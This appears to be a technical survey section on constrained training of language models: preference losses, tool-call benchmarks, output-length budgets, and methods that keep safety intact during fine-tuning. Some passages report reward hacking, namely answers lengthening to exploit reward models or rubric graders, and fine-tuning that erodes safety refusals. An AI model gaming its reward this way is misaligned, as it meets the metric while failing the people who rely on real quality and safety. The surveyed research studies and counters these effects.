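Suppose both answers are 20 tokens long and start with a log-probability of −1 per token, which is a probability of about 37 percent. Training lowers the preferred answer to −1.5 per token (22 percent) and the rejected one to −3 (5 percent). The table shows the effect on four losses, two of which are explained below, with the starting model as the reference.

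| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, log-probability per token | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Rejected answer, log-probability per token | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| DPO loss (β = 0.1) | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| SimPO loss (β = 2, γ = 0) | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| CPO loss (λ₀ = 1) | 20.7 | 30.0 |
| Cal-DPO loss (β = 0.1) | 50.7 | 1,450 |

This counts as almost complete success under both DPO and SimPO, even though the whole preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less likely than before. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, and the training data doesn't show whether those are any good. This may be harmless if the model now says the same thing in other words, but the loss doesn't ensure that.

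### Penalties, targets and limits

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) adds a fixed penalty for making the preferred answer unlikely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w|x)-\log\pi(y_l|x)\big) - \lambda_0\log\pi(y_w|x)$$

The last term is the loss from supervised fine-tuning, multiplied by λ₀. In the example it outweighs the gain from the wider gap, so the CPO loss goes up. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives a similar term by looking for the best language model under a pessimistic choice of reward model. It shows that a supervised loss implicitly provides the same protection as this pessimism. But CPO's penalty has no stopping point either, since it keeps pushing the preferred answer towards a probability of 1.

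Cal-DPO does have one. It adds two squared terms to the DPO loss:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}+\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β = 0.1, the preferred answer's log-probability should rise by 5 and the rejected answer's should fall by 5. Hounie and colleagues point out that this amounts to a relaxed per-prompt constraint, in which each answer has an exact target and a squared penalty for missing it. Because the targets are relative to the reference model, some are impossible to meet. If the reference model already gives a short answer a probability of 50 percent, raising its log-probability by 5 would require a probability of about 7,400 percent.

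Hounie and colleagues instead use the absolute limits described earlier, with a floor for the preferred answer and a ceiling for each wrong one:

$$\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x) \ge \varepsilon_{\mathrm{win}}, \qquad \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x) \le \varepsilon_{\mathrm{lose}}$$

Once a pair is comfortably within both limits, widening the gap further brings no benefit.

The tool-use experiment set a lenient standard of "good enough" for right answers and an extreme one for wrong answers. The floor for right answers was −2 per token, or a probability of about 14 percent, which would allow the fall from −1 to −1.5 in the example. The ceiling for wrong answers was −20 per token. Picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 128,000, roughly the size of Llama 3.2's, would give an average of about −11.8, so the model had to make a wrong answer much less likely than random picking would.

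### Choosing when to call a tool

The experiment used When2Call, a dataset that tests whether a model uses outside tools only when appropriate. For example, if a user asks for a flight to Lisbon without giving a date, the model should ask for the date instead of inventing one. The data contain 4,500 queries that require a tool, 3,000 that require a follow-up question and 3,000 that the available tools cannot answer. A direct answer is always wrong in this benchmark and counts as a hallucination. The general formulation limits all three wrong behaviours, but each training pair contains only one randomly chosen wrong behaviour.

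Hounie and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B and xLAM-2-1b, a model that specialises in tool calls. Both have about 1 billion parameters. They compared per-prompt limits, with and without relaxation, to an average limit, a fixed penalty and four preference losses. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often the model is right when it chooses a behaviour and the share of relevant cases it catches. The macro score is the unweighted average of the three categories, and results for trained models are averages over three runs.

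| Training | Llama: tool call | Llama: follow-up | Llama: cannot answer | Llama: macro | xLAM: tool call | xLAM: follow-up | xLAM: cannot answer | xLAM: macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 24.7 | 57.2 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO | 75.4 | 72.4 | 72.5 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 75.3 | 82.4 | 78.6 |
| SimPO | 78.0 | 72.3 | 76.7 | 75.7 | 74.0 | 72.1 | 81.4 | 75.9 |
| CPO | 80.8 | 72.9 | 86.7 | 80.1 | 82.0 | 70.5 | 83.4 | 78.7 |
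| Cal-DPO | 78.8 | 72.8 | 81.9 | 77.8 | 80.8 | 76.6 | 84.9 | 80.8 |
| Fixed penalty | 74.3 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 79.5 | 71.6 | 81.5 | 77.6 |
| Average limit | 77.1 | 60.2 | 87.1 | 74.8 | 84.1 | 75.8 | 86.2 | 82.0 |
| Per-prompt limit | 79.3 | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 83.6 | 80.9 | 86.1 | 83.5 |
| Relaxed per-prompt limit | 79.6 | 76.9 | 80.0 | 78.8 | 84.0 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 83.8 |

All the methods did much better than the original models, which gave direct answers more than half the time. On xLAM, relaxed per-prompt limits had the highest macro score, ahead of average limits, Cal-DPO and SimPO. They beat average limits by 1.8 points, nearly all of it from follow-up questions, where they scored 5.3 points higher. The two methods scored almost the same in the other categories.

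CPO had the highest macro score on Llama, at 80.1 against 78.8 for relaxed limits. This lead is no larger than the spread in CPO's results across the three runs, so it could be due to chance. The two methods differed more clearly on individual skills. CPO was much better at recognising queries it could not answer (86.7 against 80.0) but worse at asking follow-up questions (72.9 against 76.9). A developer who mainly wants to stop a model from attempting impossible tasks might reasonably choose CPO.

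Per-prompt limits gave more even results than most of the other methods. On Llama, the gap between the best and worst categories was 3.1 points with relaxation, compared with 13.8 for CPO and 26.9 for the average limit. The 26.9 figure is uncertain because the average limit's follow-up score varied widely from run to run. A small gap is also not enough by itself, since DPO's gap on Llama was 3.0 points but its scores were lower in every category.

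An overall accuracy figure can hide these differences. SimPO and strict per-prompt limits had nearly the same length-normalised accuracy on Llama, 79.1 and 79.5 percent, although their follow-up scores were almost 5 points apart. On the test data, SimPO lowered the probability of the preferred answers as well as the wrong ones, as in the numerical example, while per-prompt limits kept the preferred answers likely. CPO and Cal-DPO did worse on the hardest cases, where the probabilities of some answers remained far from what the developers wanted.

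The fixed penalty, average limit and per-prompt limit are the fairest comparison because they share an objective and differ mainly in how they weight violations. Per-prompt limits beat the other two on both models. In the worst 5 percent of test cases, answers trained with per-prompt limits missed their limits by an average of 9.4 per token, against 18 with an average limit. For a wrong answer with a ceiling of −20, a miss of 9.4 would put it at about −10.6, which is still very unlikely, while a miss of 18 would put it at −2, the level required of a correct answer.

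Hounie and colleagues also say that per-prompt limits gave a better average objective than average limits in all three tasks. For tool use, where the objective is closeness to the reference model, their figures don't support this. The average KL divergence was 7.5 with per-prompt limits and 7 with an average limit, and the results varied enough between runs that neither method has a clear advantage.

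The comparison with the preference losses is harder to interpret on xLAM, because the researchers tuned every method on Llama and reused the settings. The settings for per-prompt limits transferred well, but CPO's transferred badly. CPO's macro score varied by nearly 7 points between runs and might have improved with retuning. The advantage of per-prompt limits over preference losses may not extend to other kinds of data, since they ranked no more test pairs correctly than SimPO on a general set of preference pairs.

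The test is also easier than real tool use. For each query, the researchers compared the probabilities of four ready-made answers and counted the most likely one as the model's choice. The model never had to write a follow-up question or fill in a tool call. And since a direct answer is never correct in When2Call, a model that never answered directly would get a perfect hallucination score of 0 percent. Both per-prompt methods got that score on xLAM, which could mean good judgement about tools or a habit of never answering directly.

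## Limiting output length

Length is easier to constrain than safety or preference, because a program can count tokens exactly. Deciding how many tokens an answer needs is harder, because extra tokens are sometimes padding but can also make the answer correct.

### Why training makes answers longer

People often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore leaves open whether the correlation between length and preference should be zero. Problems arise when a reward model gives credit for length itself. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between length and score across 4,000 answers scored by a reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data.

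This bias toward longer answers can account for most of what RLHF appears to achieve. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. On WebGPT, whose questions call for long answers, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards within each band, only 2 percent of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27 percent for a conversation dataset and 53 percent for technical questions, where answers were already close to the maximum length.

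Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting model to the starting one 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary RLHF. Even if the judges favour long answers, that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a win rate of only 48 percent, with an average of 141 tokens compared with 118 for the length-only model. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetition, so the model has to lengthen its answers by adding description.

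Newer reward models seem less biased toward long answers. *PIKA* (2025) reports that a reward model chose the longest of five answers for 30.8 percent of prompts, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An older model picked the correct answer 83.7 percent of the time when it was verbose and 49.5 percent when it was concise. For a newer 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 71.0 and 84.9 percent, which shows a bias toward concise answers instead.

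Other kinds of reward can make answers grow longer again. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training on written criteria. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had almost no relation to meeting criteria that required something to be absent. AI judges also favor long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 preferred them even when they were wrong. To correct for this bias, the safety experiment with per-prompt limits used a length-controlled win rate. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), that correction raises the benchmark's agreement with a leaderboard based on users' votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

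Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and this working gets longer during training even when a program checks the result and the reward has no length bias. Such a reward doesn't penalize extra tokens, and using more of them improves accuracy. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) found in *L1* that accuracy rises roughly in line with the logarithm of length, so each doubling of the tokens brings about the same improvement. But much of the working is unnecessary. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which cut its output on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from 5,560 to 1,938 tokens per problem, while accuracy went from 82.9 to 83.2 percent.

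### Penalties on length

Singhal and colleagues tried to shorten answers by subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward, but the reward failed to rise during training on two of their three datasets. On the third, answers shrank from 94 to 72 tokens, but the new model won only 44 percent of comparisons with the ordinary RLHF model. They also balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers had no advantage, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing.

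A penalty can also shorten answers but make the model worse in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on a learned reward minus 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The penalties shortened the answers, but the model became overconfident and got more of the open-ended trivia questions wrong. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy didn't change. Their explanation is that a reward model has several biases, and suppressing one pushes training towards the others. A token budget would not prevent this, because its multiplier also penalises length. The risk is smaller when a program checks whether the answer is right.

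Length penalties can be gentler than a fixed deduction per token. DAPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for reasoning models, penalises only answers that come close to the maximum length, and the penalty grows as they approach it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) adapts this to different token budgets by measuring the excess as a share of the budget. While the penalty is still growing, another 500 tokens add 0.25 points to it on a budget of 1,000 but only 0.05 on a budget of 5,000. The Adaptive Length Penalty, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, instead penalises length more on prompts the model usually gets right, leaving it more room on hard ones.

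Preference losses need a different correction for length. DPO adds up the changes in log-probability over all the tokens in an answer. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.1, a 100-token answer gains 10 and a 500-token answer gains 50. SimPO removes the longer answer's advantage by averaging over tokens, so both answers gain 0.1. But SimPO doesn't let the developer specify a particular length.

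### Target lengths and cut-offs

L1 puts the desired length in the prompt. During training, Aggarwal and Welleck added an instruction to think for *n* tokens, with *n* chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. The first version, L1-Exact, learns from the reward

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n - L|$$

where *L* is the length of the answer and α = 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. A second version, L1-Max, treats *n* as a maximum:

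$$\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha(n-L)+0.5,\;0,\;1\big)$$

The clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. Wrong answers always score zero, and shorter correct answers score higher than longer ones.

The user of an L1 model can choose a new length for every question without retraining the model. Average lengths came within about 3 percent of the target on mathematics but missed it by 20 to 40 percent on other subjects. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the South Korean company Naver later used both rewards to train a commercial model, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The weakness of the method is its fixed α, which Aggarwal and Welleck did not tune extensively. They note that a lower value favours correctness and a higher one favours the target length.

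ThinkPrune limits length without a weighted length penalty. Hou and colleagues cut off every answer at a token limit and give a reward of 1 only if the remaining text contains the correct result. They lower the limit in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000 tokens. After each stage they keep the version with the shortest answers, provided its accuracy on older contest problems is no more than a tenth below the original model's. This selection rule is also a form of constrained optimization, since it minimizes length subject to a limit on lost accuracy.

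Lowering the limit gradually helped small models keep more of their accuracy. With this schedule, DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 65.7 percent accuracy at 5,914 tokens to 63.2 percent at 3,370. Going straight to a 2,000-token limit gave 61.7 percent at about the same length. QwQ-32B, one of the few larger models in this literature, fell from 85.6 to 82.4 percent while its answers shrank by almost half, and the gradual schedule did not improve its accuracy. The limit applied only during training. When the tests allowed longer answers, DeepScaleR still used 5,301 tokens per problem on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the hardest of the four test sets.

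### A token budget with a multiplier

LACONIC, released in February 2026, limits the average length to a budget *B* and lets training find the weight. Liu and colleagues build it on GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Each answer's score is

$$r - \lambda\,\max\!\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\,0\right)$$

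where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After each batch, with an average length of *L̄*, the multiplier rises if the batch was over budget and falls if it was under, as in Safe RLHF:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\lambda + \eta\Big(\frac{\bar L}{B}-1\Big),\;0,\;\Lambda\right)$$

Here η is the step size and Λ is a ceiling on the multiplier. If λ reaches zero, the next step is ordinary GRPO.

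An answer within the budget gets no bonus for being even shorter, but it lowers the average that controls the multiplier λ. This multiplier can therefore fall again, unlike the one in RePO, which only grows.

The table shows how different rewards score the same answers, with a limit or target of 2,000 tokens. The two LACONIC columns use λ = 0.6, and L1-Max uses α = 0.0003.

| Answer | ThinkPrune | L1-Max | LACONIC | LACONIC without the zero floor |
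|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Under LACONIC, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens exceeds the 2,000-token budget by 50%, so it loses 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and receives a reward of 0.7. ThinkPrune gives the same answer a reward of zero, which is harsh when a problem requires a long answer.

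Liu and colleagues changed the cost because the textbook version, shown in the last column, has no floor at zero and so rewards short answers even when they are wrong. A wrong answer of ten tokens would score almost 0.6, nearly as much as the correct 3,000-token answer. When they trained a small mathematics model with the textbook version, its accuracy during training dropped from 40 to 8 percent and its answers shrank to fewer than ten tokens. The model later recovered and finished almost level with LACONIC, but a developer who stopped training during the drop would have had a useless model.

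The ceiling guards against a similar mistake. If λ grows too large, a long correct answer can score less than a short wrong one. Liu and colleagues prevent this by setting

$$\Lambda = \frac{B}{L_{\max}-B}$$

where *L*_max is the longest answer allowed in training. With *B* = 2,000 and *L*_max = 4,000, the ceiling is 1. At that value, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens ties with a short wrong one at zero, and any shorter correct answer beats it. With λ at 1.5, a correct answer of 3,500 tokens would score −0.125 and lose.

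Liu and colleagues prove that the floor and ceiling together lower average reward by at most *B*/*L*_max, compared with the best model that meets the budget. Here that bound is 0.5, or 50 percentage points of accuracy. The original model in their main experiment was 51 percent accurate, so a loss within this bound could remove almost all of its accuracy. The proof also assumes that average length changes smoothly with λ, which may not hold without a KL term, as the earlier three-response example showed. The case for LACONIC therefore rests on its experiments.

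### What the budget cost in accuracy

The main test used DeepScaleR-1.5B and four sets of mathematics problems. Pass@1 is the share of problems the model solves at the first attempt. Liu and colleagues allowed at most about 4,000 tokens per answer in all their training runs, while the tests allowed about 32,000.

| Training | Pass@1, average | Tokens, average | Pass@1, AIME | Tokens, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
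| None | 51.06% | 5,176 | 38.75% | 8,140 |
| GRPO, no length cost | 48.40% | 3,484 | 29.58% | 6,122 |
| L1-Exact | 44.56% | 3,904 | 22.02% | 4,138 |
| L1-Max | 45.42% | 2,231 | 25.12% | 2,979 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.71% | 2,819 | 35.00% | 4,598 |
| LACONIC, *B* = 2,000 | 50.28% | 2,462 | 34.79% | 3,976 |

LACONIC cut the average length by 52 percent and lost less than one point of accuracy. ThinkPrune came close, scoring 0.6 points lower than LACONIC and using about 360 more tokens. L1-Max gave the shortest answers but lost 5.6 points of accuracy. The task is harder for L1, because one model has to handle any length the user asks for, while LACONIC trains for a single budget.

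LACONIC's accuracy fell by 4 points on the difficult problems in AIME, but a 4-point gain on another test set, Minerva, offset this loss in the average. Some of the shortening also didn't come from the multiplier, since plain GRPO with the 4,000-token maximum reduced length by a third. The fairest measure of LACONIC's contribution is therefore its improvement over plain GRPO, which was a further saving of about 1,000 tokens and 1.9 points more accuracy.

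Tighter budgets reduced accuracy further. With *B* = 1,000, the model averaged 1,643 tokens and solved 47.05 percent of the problems. With the same budget, the larger Qwen3-8B solved 52.2 percent using 1,096 tokens, compared with 55.0 percent using 2,042 for plain GRPO. Liu and colleagues also tested DeepScaleR on science, law-school admission and general-knowledge questions, where LACONIC used 44 percent fewer tokens than GRPO and scored only 0.6 points lower. But two of these three tests are multiple-choice exams on which all the models scored close to chance, so their accuracy could not fall much.

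### Adaptive and fixed weights

Liu and colleagues also trained with λ fixed at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.05 and *B* = 1,000. The two smaller weights gave longer, less accurate answers than LACONIC. With the largest, answers were slightly shorter, at 1,528 tokens, but the model solved only 41.5 percent of the problems, 5.5 percentage points fewer than LACONIC. This seems to be stronger evidence for an adaptive multiplier than the Safe RLHF study's results with seven fixed weights. Oddly, accuracy was 1.6 percentage points lower with a weight of 0.001 than with no penalty, even though that weight takes only 0.003 off the reward for a 4,000-token answer. Differences between training runs may account for part of that gap.

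*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, December 2025) gives a less favourable picture of adaptive weights. It uses nearly the same method, with a one-sided length penalty and a multiplier that follows the average. It scores correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, then clips the total to that range. A wrong answer therefore gets −1 however long it is, and a correct one can't score lower, although it can still tie with a wrong one if it is far too long. The clip serves the same purpose as LACONIC's formula for the ceiling.

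They compared adaptive and fixed weights on two models, using contest mathematics problems:

| Model and target length | Weight | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No length training | 33.1% | 15,727 |
| Target 4,000 | Fixed at 0.1 | 31.5% | 6,635 |
| Target 4,000 | Adaptive | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | No length training | 75.5% | 19,553 |
| Target 12,000 | Fixed at 0.2 | 73.5% | 15,953 |
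| Target 12,000 | Adaptive | 74.6% | 14,428 |
| Target 8,000 | Fixed at 0.2 | 69.9% | 12,072 |
| Target 8,000 | Adaptive | 70.1% | 12,042 |

The adaptive weight was clearly better on the smaller model, where it cut token use by 63 percent with no loss of accuracy. On the 4-billion-parameter model with a target of 8,000 tokens, the adaptive and fixed weights gave almost the same results, and both reduced accuracy by more than 5 points. This is probably because the fixed weight of 0.2 happened to suit that target. Each fixed run used only one weight, so, as in Safe RLHF, the comparison mainly shows the benefit of not having to search for a good weight.

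Shortening answers also reduced the stronger model's performance more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had learned by imitating a larger model's long answers, without reinforcement learning of its own, and Hou and colleagues found that such a model's answers could be shortened with almost no loss in performance. DeepScaleR and QwQ-32B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, lost 2 to 3 points. The effect of a length limit on performance therefore depends heavily on how much padding the starting model's answers contain.

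LACONIC and Leash use one multiplier for every question. In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that this applies the same trade-off to all prompts at any one time. For a model that reasons about video, they recalculate the weights on accuracy, format and length for each group of answers, based on how much the scores agree or conflict. Their model used 13 to 39 percent fewer tokens than versions with hand-tuned weights, at similar accuracy. But these weights don't respond to how far the average length is over a limit, so the method loses the main advantage of a budget, that the developer can state it in advance.

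### Logarithmic barriers

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, enforce limits without a learned multiplier. Their objective is the ordinary loss from supervised fine-tuning, so the model learns its task and meets the limits in the same run. To this they add a logarithmic barrier, a term that grows steeply as an average approaches its limit from inside. For a limit with *z* as the amount by which the average exceeds it (negative when the average is within the limit), the barrier is

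$$\mathcal{B}(z) = \begin{cases} -\mu\log(-z) & \text{if } z \le -\mu^2 \\[4pt] \dfrac{z}{\mu} + \mu - \mu\log\mu^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A pure logarithm would be undefined outside the limit, so the second line continues it as a straight line. The slope of this curve, μ/max(−*z*, μ²), acts as the multiplier:

| Position of the average | Weight, μ = 0.1 | Weight, μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
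| Inside the limit by 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Inside by 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Inside by 0.01 | 10 | 1 |
| At the limit or over it | 10 | 100 |

Training starts with a large μ and gradually shrinks it, so the limit is soft at first. By the end, the barrier has little effect on a model well within the limit but a strong effect on one that exceeds it. Starting with a tiny μ would make training unstable. Like the switching penalty of Pandit and colleagues, the barrier has no multiplier that can build up and overshoot.

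Dhillon and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum length. They fine-tuned the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on a set of conversations, and without limits its answers averaged 121.6 tokens. With a range of 50 to 75 tokens the average was 64.4, and with 75 to 87.5 it was 82.9. In new conversations, the average length stayed within the limits for all ten ranges they tried. The fine-tuning loss barely changed, at 0.804 to 0.811 compared with 0.805 without limits. That loss measures how well the model predicts the dataset's own answers, not the quality of the answers it writes, so a 64-token answer may leave out something useful without affecting the loss.

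Dhillon and colleagues compared barriers with learned multipliers only for limits on helpfulness and harmlessness. The multipliers pushed the model further inside the limits than necessary and gave a slightly higher loss (at least 0.822, against 0.820 or less for barriers). They also found learned multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate. In Liu and colleagues' LACONIC, however, a tenfold change in the multiplier's step size changed accuracy by less than one point.

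### Shorter passages in the prompt

Tokens in the prompt cost money too. Many systems search a collection of documents and paste the best passages into the prompt. Hounie and colleagues trained a re-ranker, a small model that orders the retrieved passages without editing them, to prefer short ones. This shortens the prompt but doesn't change the length of the language model's answers.

Training here aims to rank shorter passages higher, subject to a constraint on relevance. Each training query comes with one relevant passage and nine others. The relevant passage must score at least ε higher than each of the others, and this constraint applies to every query separately.

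Two measures summarise the results. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the position of the relevant passage, so it is 1 if that passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The length score divides each irrelevant passage's length by its position among the irrelevant passages, then adds up the results, so it is lower when the long ones are near the bottom.

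| Training | MRR | Length score | Average length of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.740 | 203 | 73.6 tokens |
| Per-query limit, ε = 3 | 0.743 | 186 | 67.0 tokens |
| Per-query limit, ε = 1 | 0.727 | 177 | 62.1 tokens |
| Average limit, best MRR | 0.638 | 168 | 56.5 tokens |
| Fixed penalty, best MRR | 0.619 | 198 | 71.5 tokens |

With ε = 3, the top three passages were 9 percent shorter and relevance was the same. The MRR of 0.743 comes from a single configuration. Over repeated runs, MRR averaged 0.73, with a spread of 0.01, compared with 0.74 for the relevance-only model, so the constraint preserved relevance but did not improve it.

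The average limit did far worse, even though Hounie and colleagues tried required margins of up to 100. A re-ranker can meet an average margin by scoring the relevant passage much higher on easy queries while still ranking it wrongly on hard ones. This is the same effect as safety compensation. The gap of 0.1 in MRR is much larger than the advantage per-prompt limits had in the safety experiment.

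The saving in length, however, depends heavily on α, the strength of the squared penalty in the augmented Lagrangian. Raising α from 1 to 1,000 left MRR at 0.742 but raised the length score to 202, almost back to the relevance-only level. Hounie and colleagues describe performance as stable over this range, which is true of relevance but not of length. They also chose queries whose irrelevant passages varied as much as possible in length. The saving would probably be smaller on ordinary search results, which would have fewer short passages to swap in.

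## Protecting earlier training while the model changes

Training a model on something new can undo the effects of earlier training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after two further stages of training. The first stage taught it to reason through hard problems. The second taught it to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples with either short refusals or longer, reasoned ones.

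| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training, short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then safety training, reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Each training stage damaged some of what the model had learned in the stage before. The short refusals all came with the same brief reasoning, so they may also have taught the model to end its reasoning early.

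Fine-tuning a model even on harmless data can make it unsafe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 examples with no harmful content. The models had refused almost every harmful request before this, but afterwards they gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7 percent.

A KL penalty limits damage to earlier training by keeping the whole model close to its starting point. Another approach removes the part of each update that would harm what the developer wants to keep.

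### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, protect safety while a model learns a new task. They start with a set of prompts and safe responses, and measure how much less likely each response has become since fine-tuning began:

$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i|x_i) - \log \pi(y_i|x_i)$$

A positive value means the safe response has lost probability. They then choose a tolerance τ and limit the share of examples that degrade by more than that:

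$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

This is a chance constraint. The main experiments used τ = 0.1, which lets a response lose about 10 percent of its probability, and α = 0.05, which lets 5 percent of examples lose more. The constraint allows some failures, which a per-prompt limit does not, but improvements on other examples can't cancel them out as they could under an average limit.

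A yes-or-no count is no use for training, because a tiny change to the model usually leaves the count where it was. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp of slope *b* that is never lower than the count:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{1+b(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0\} - \alpha \;\le\; 0$$

If the ramp meets the limit, so does the count. These are the values for single examples with *b* = 10, the slope in the main experiments:

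| Degradation Δ | Count | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (safe response more likely) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

With these settings, the ramp is ten times the degradation, with improvements counted as zero. Training therefore limits the average one-sided degradation to 0.005, which is much stricter than letting 5 percent of examples fail. If 1 percent of examples degrade by 0.5 and the rest don't change, the average reaches that limit. The result closely resembles RePO, which also stops safe answers from offsetting harmful ones.

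### Correcting the update

Ordinary fine-tuning moves the parameters in the direction −∇*L*, where *L* is the loss on the new task. Entesari and Fazlyab look for the closest direction *d* that satisfies

$$\nabla g \cdot d \;\le\; -\kappa g$$

Here κ is a positive constant. While the model is well within the limit, *g* is negative and the update may raise it. The closer the model gets to the limit, the less *g* may rise. The solution has a simple formula:

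$$d = -\nabla L - \lambda\nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{\frac{\kappa g-\nabla g\cdot\nabla L}{\|\nabla g\|^2},\;0\right\}$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters, the ordinary task update is (3, 1), and the gradient of *g* is (1, 1). This update would raise *g* at a rate of 4. The last column shows how fast the corrected update lowers the task loss.

| Position | κ*g* | λ | Corrected update | Task progress |
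|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far inside the limit | −4 | 0 | (3, 1) | 10 |
| Closer to the limit | −2 | 1 | (2, 0) | 6 |
| At the limit | 0 | 2 | (1, −1) | 2 |
| Over the limit | 2 | 3 | (0, −2) | −2 |

At the limit, the model moves along the boundary and makes four fifths less progress on the task. Over the limit, the update restores safety even though the task loss goes up. The weight λ serves the same purpose as the multiplier in Safe RLHF, but it is recalculated at each step, so it cannot build up and overshoot.

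The guarantee that the model stays within the limit assumes exact gradients. In the experiments, each update estimated the safety gradient from only ten examples, and one failure in ten is twice the 5 percent allowance. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest tightening the limit slightly to allow for this sampling error. They also trained with the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each parameter's update separately, so the model didn't move in exactly the corrected direction.

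### Fine-tuning on harmful data

Entesari and Fazlyab tested Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe responses from BeaverTails, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful. The same safe responses supplied the constraint. A classifier checked the models' answers to 700 other harmful prompts.

The table shows results for Qwen-3.5-4B when the task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It includes three other defences. SaLoRA removes a precalculated safety direction from each update. SafeGrad removes conflicts between the task gradient and a gradient that keeps the model close to its starting point. AsFT penalises updates that stray from the direction of the earlier safety training.

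| Model | Harmful responses | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 28.0% |
| Safety-trained starting model | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SaLoRA | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The chance constraint kept safety almost unchanged but lost most of the task gain. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy by 46 points, while the constrained version raised it by about 10. The constrained model was slightly less accurate than the original model before any safety training, although its accuracy varied by about 11 points between runs. The test also cut answers off at 256 tokens, so plain fine-tuning may have partly taught the model to answer briefly.

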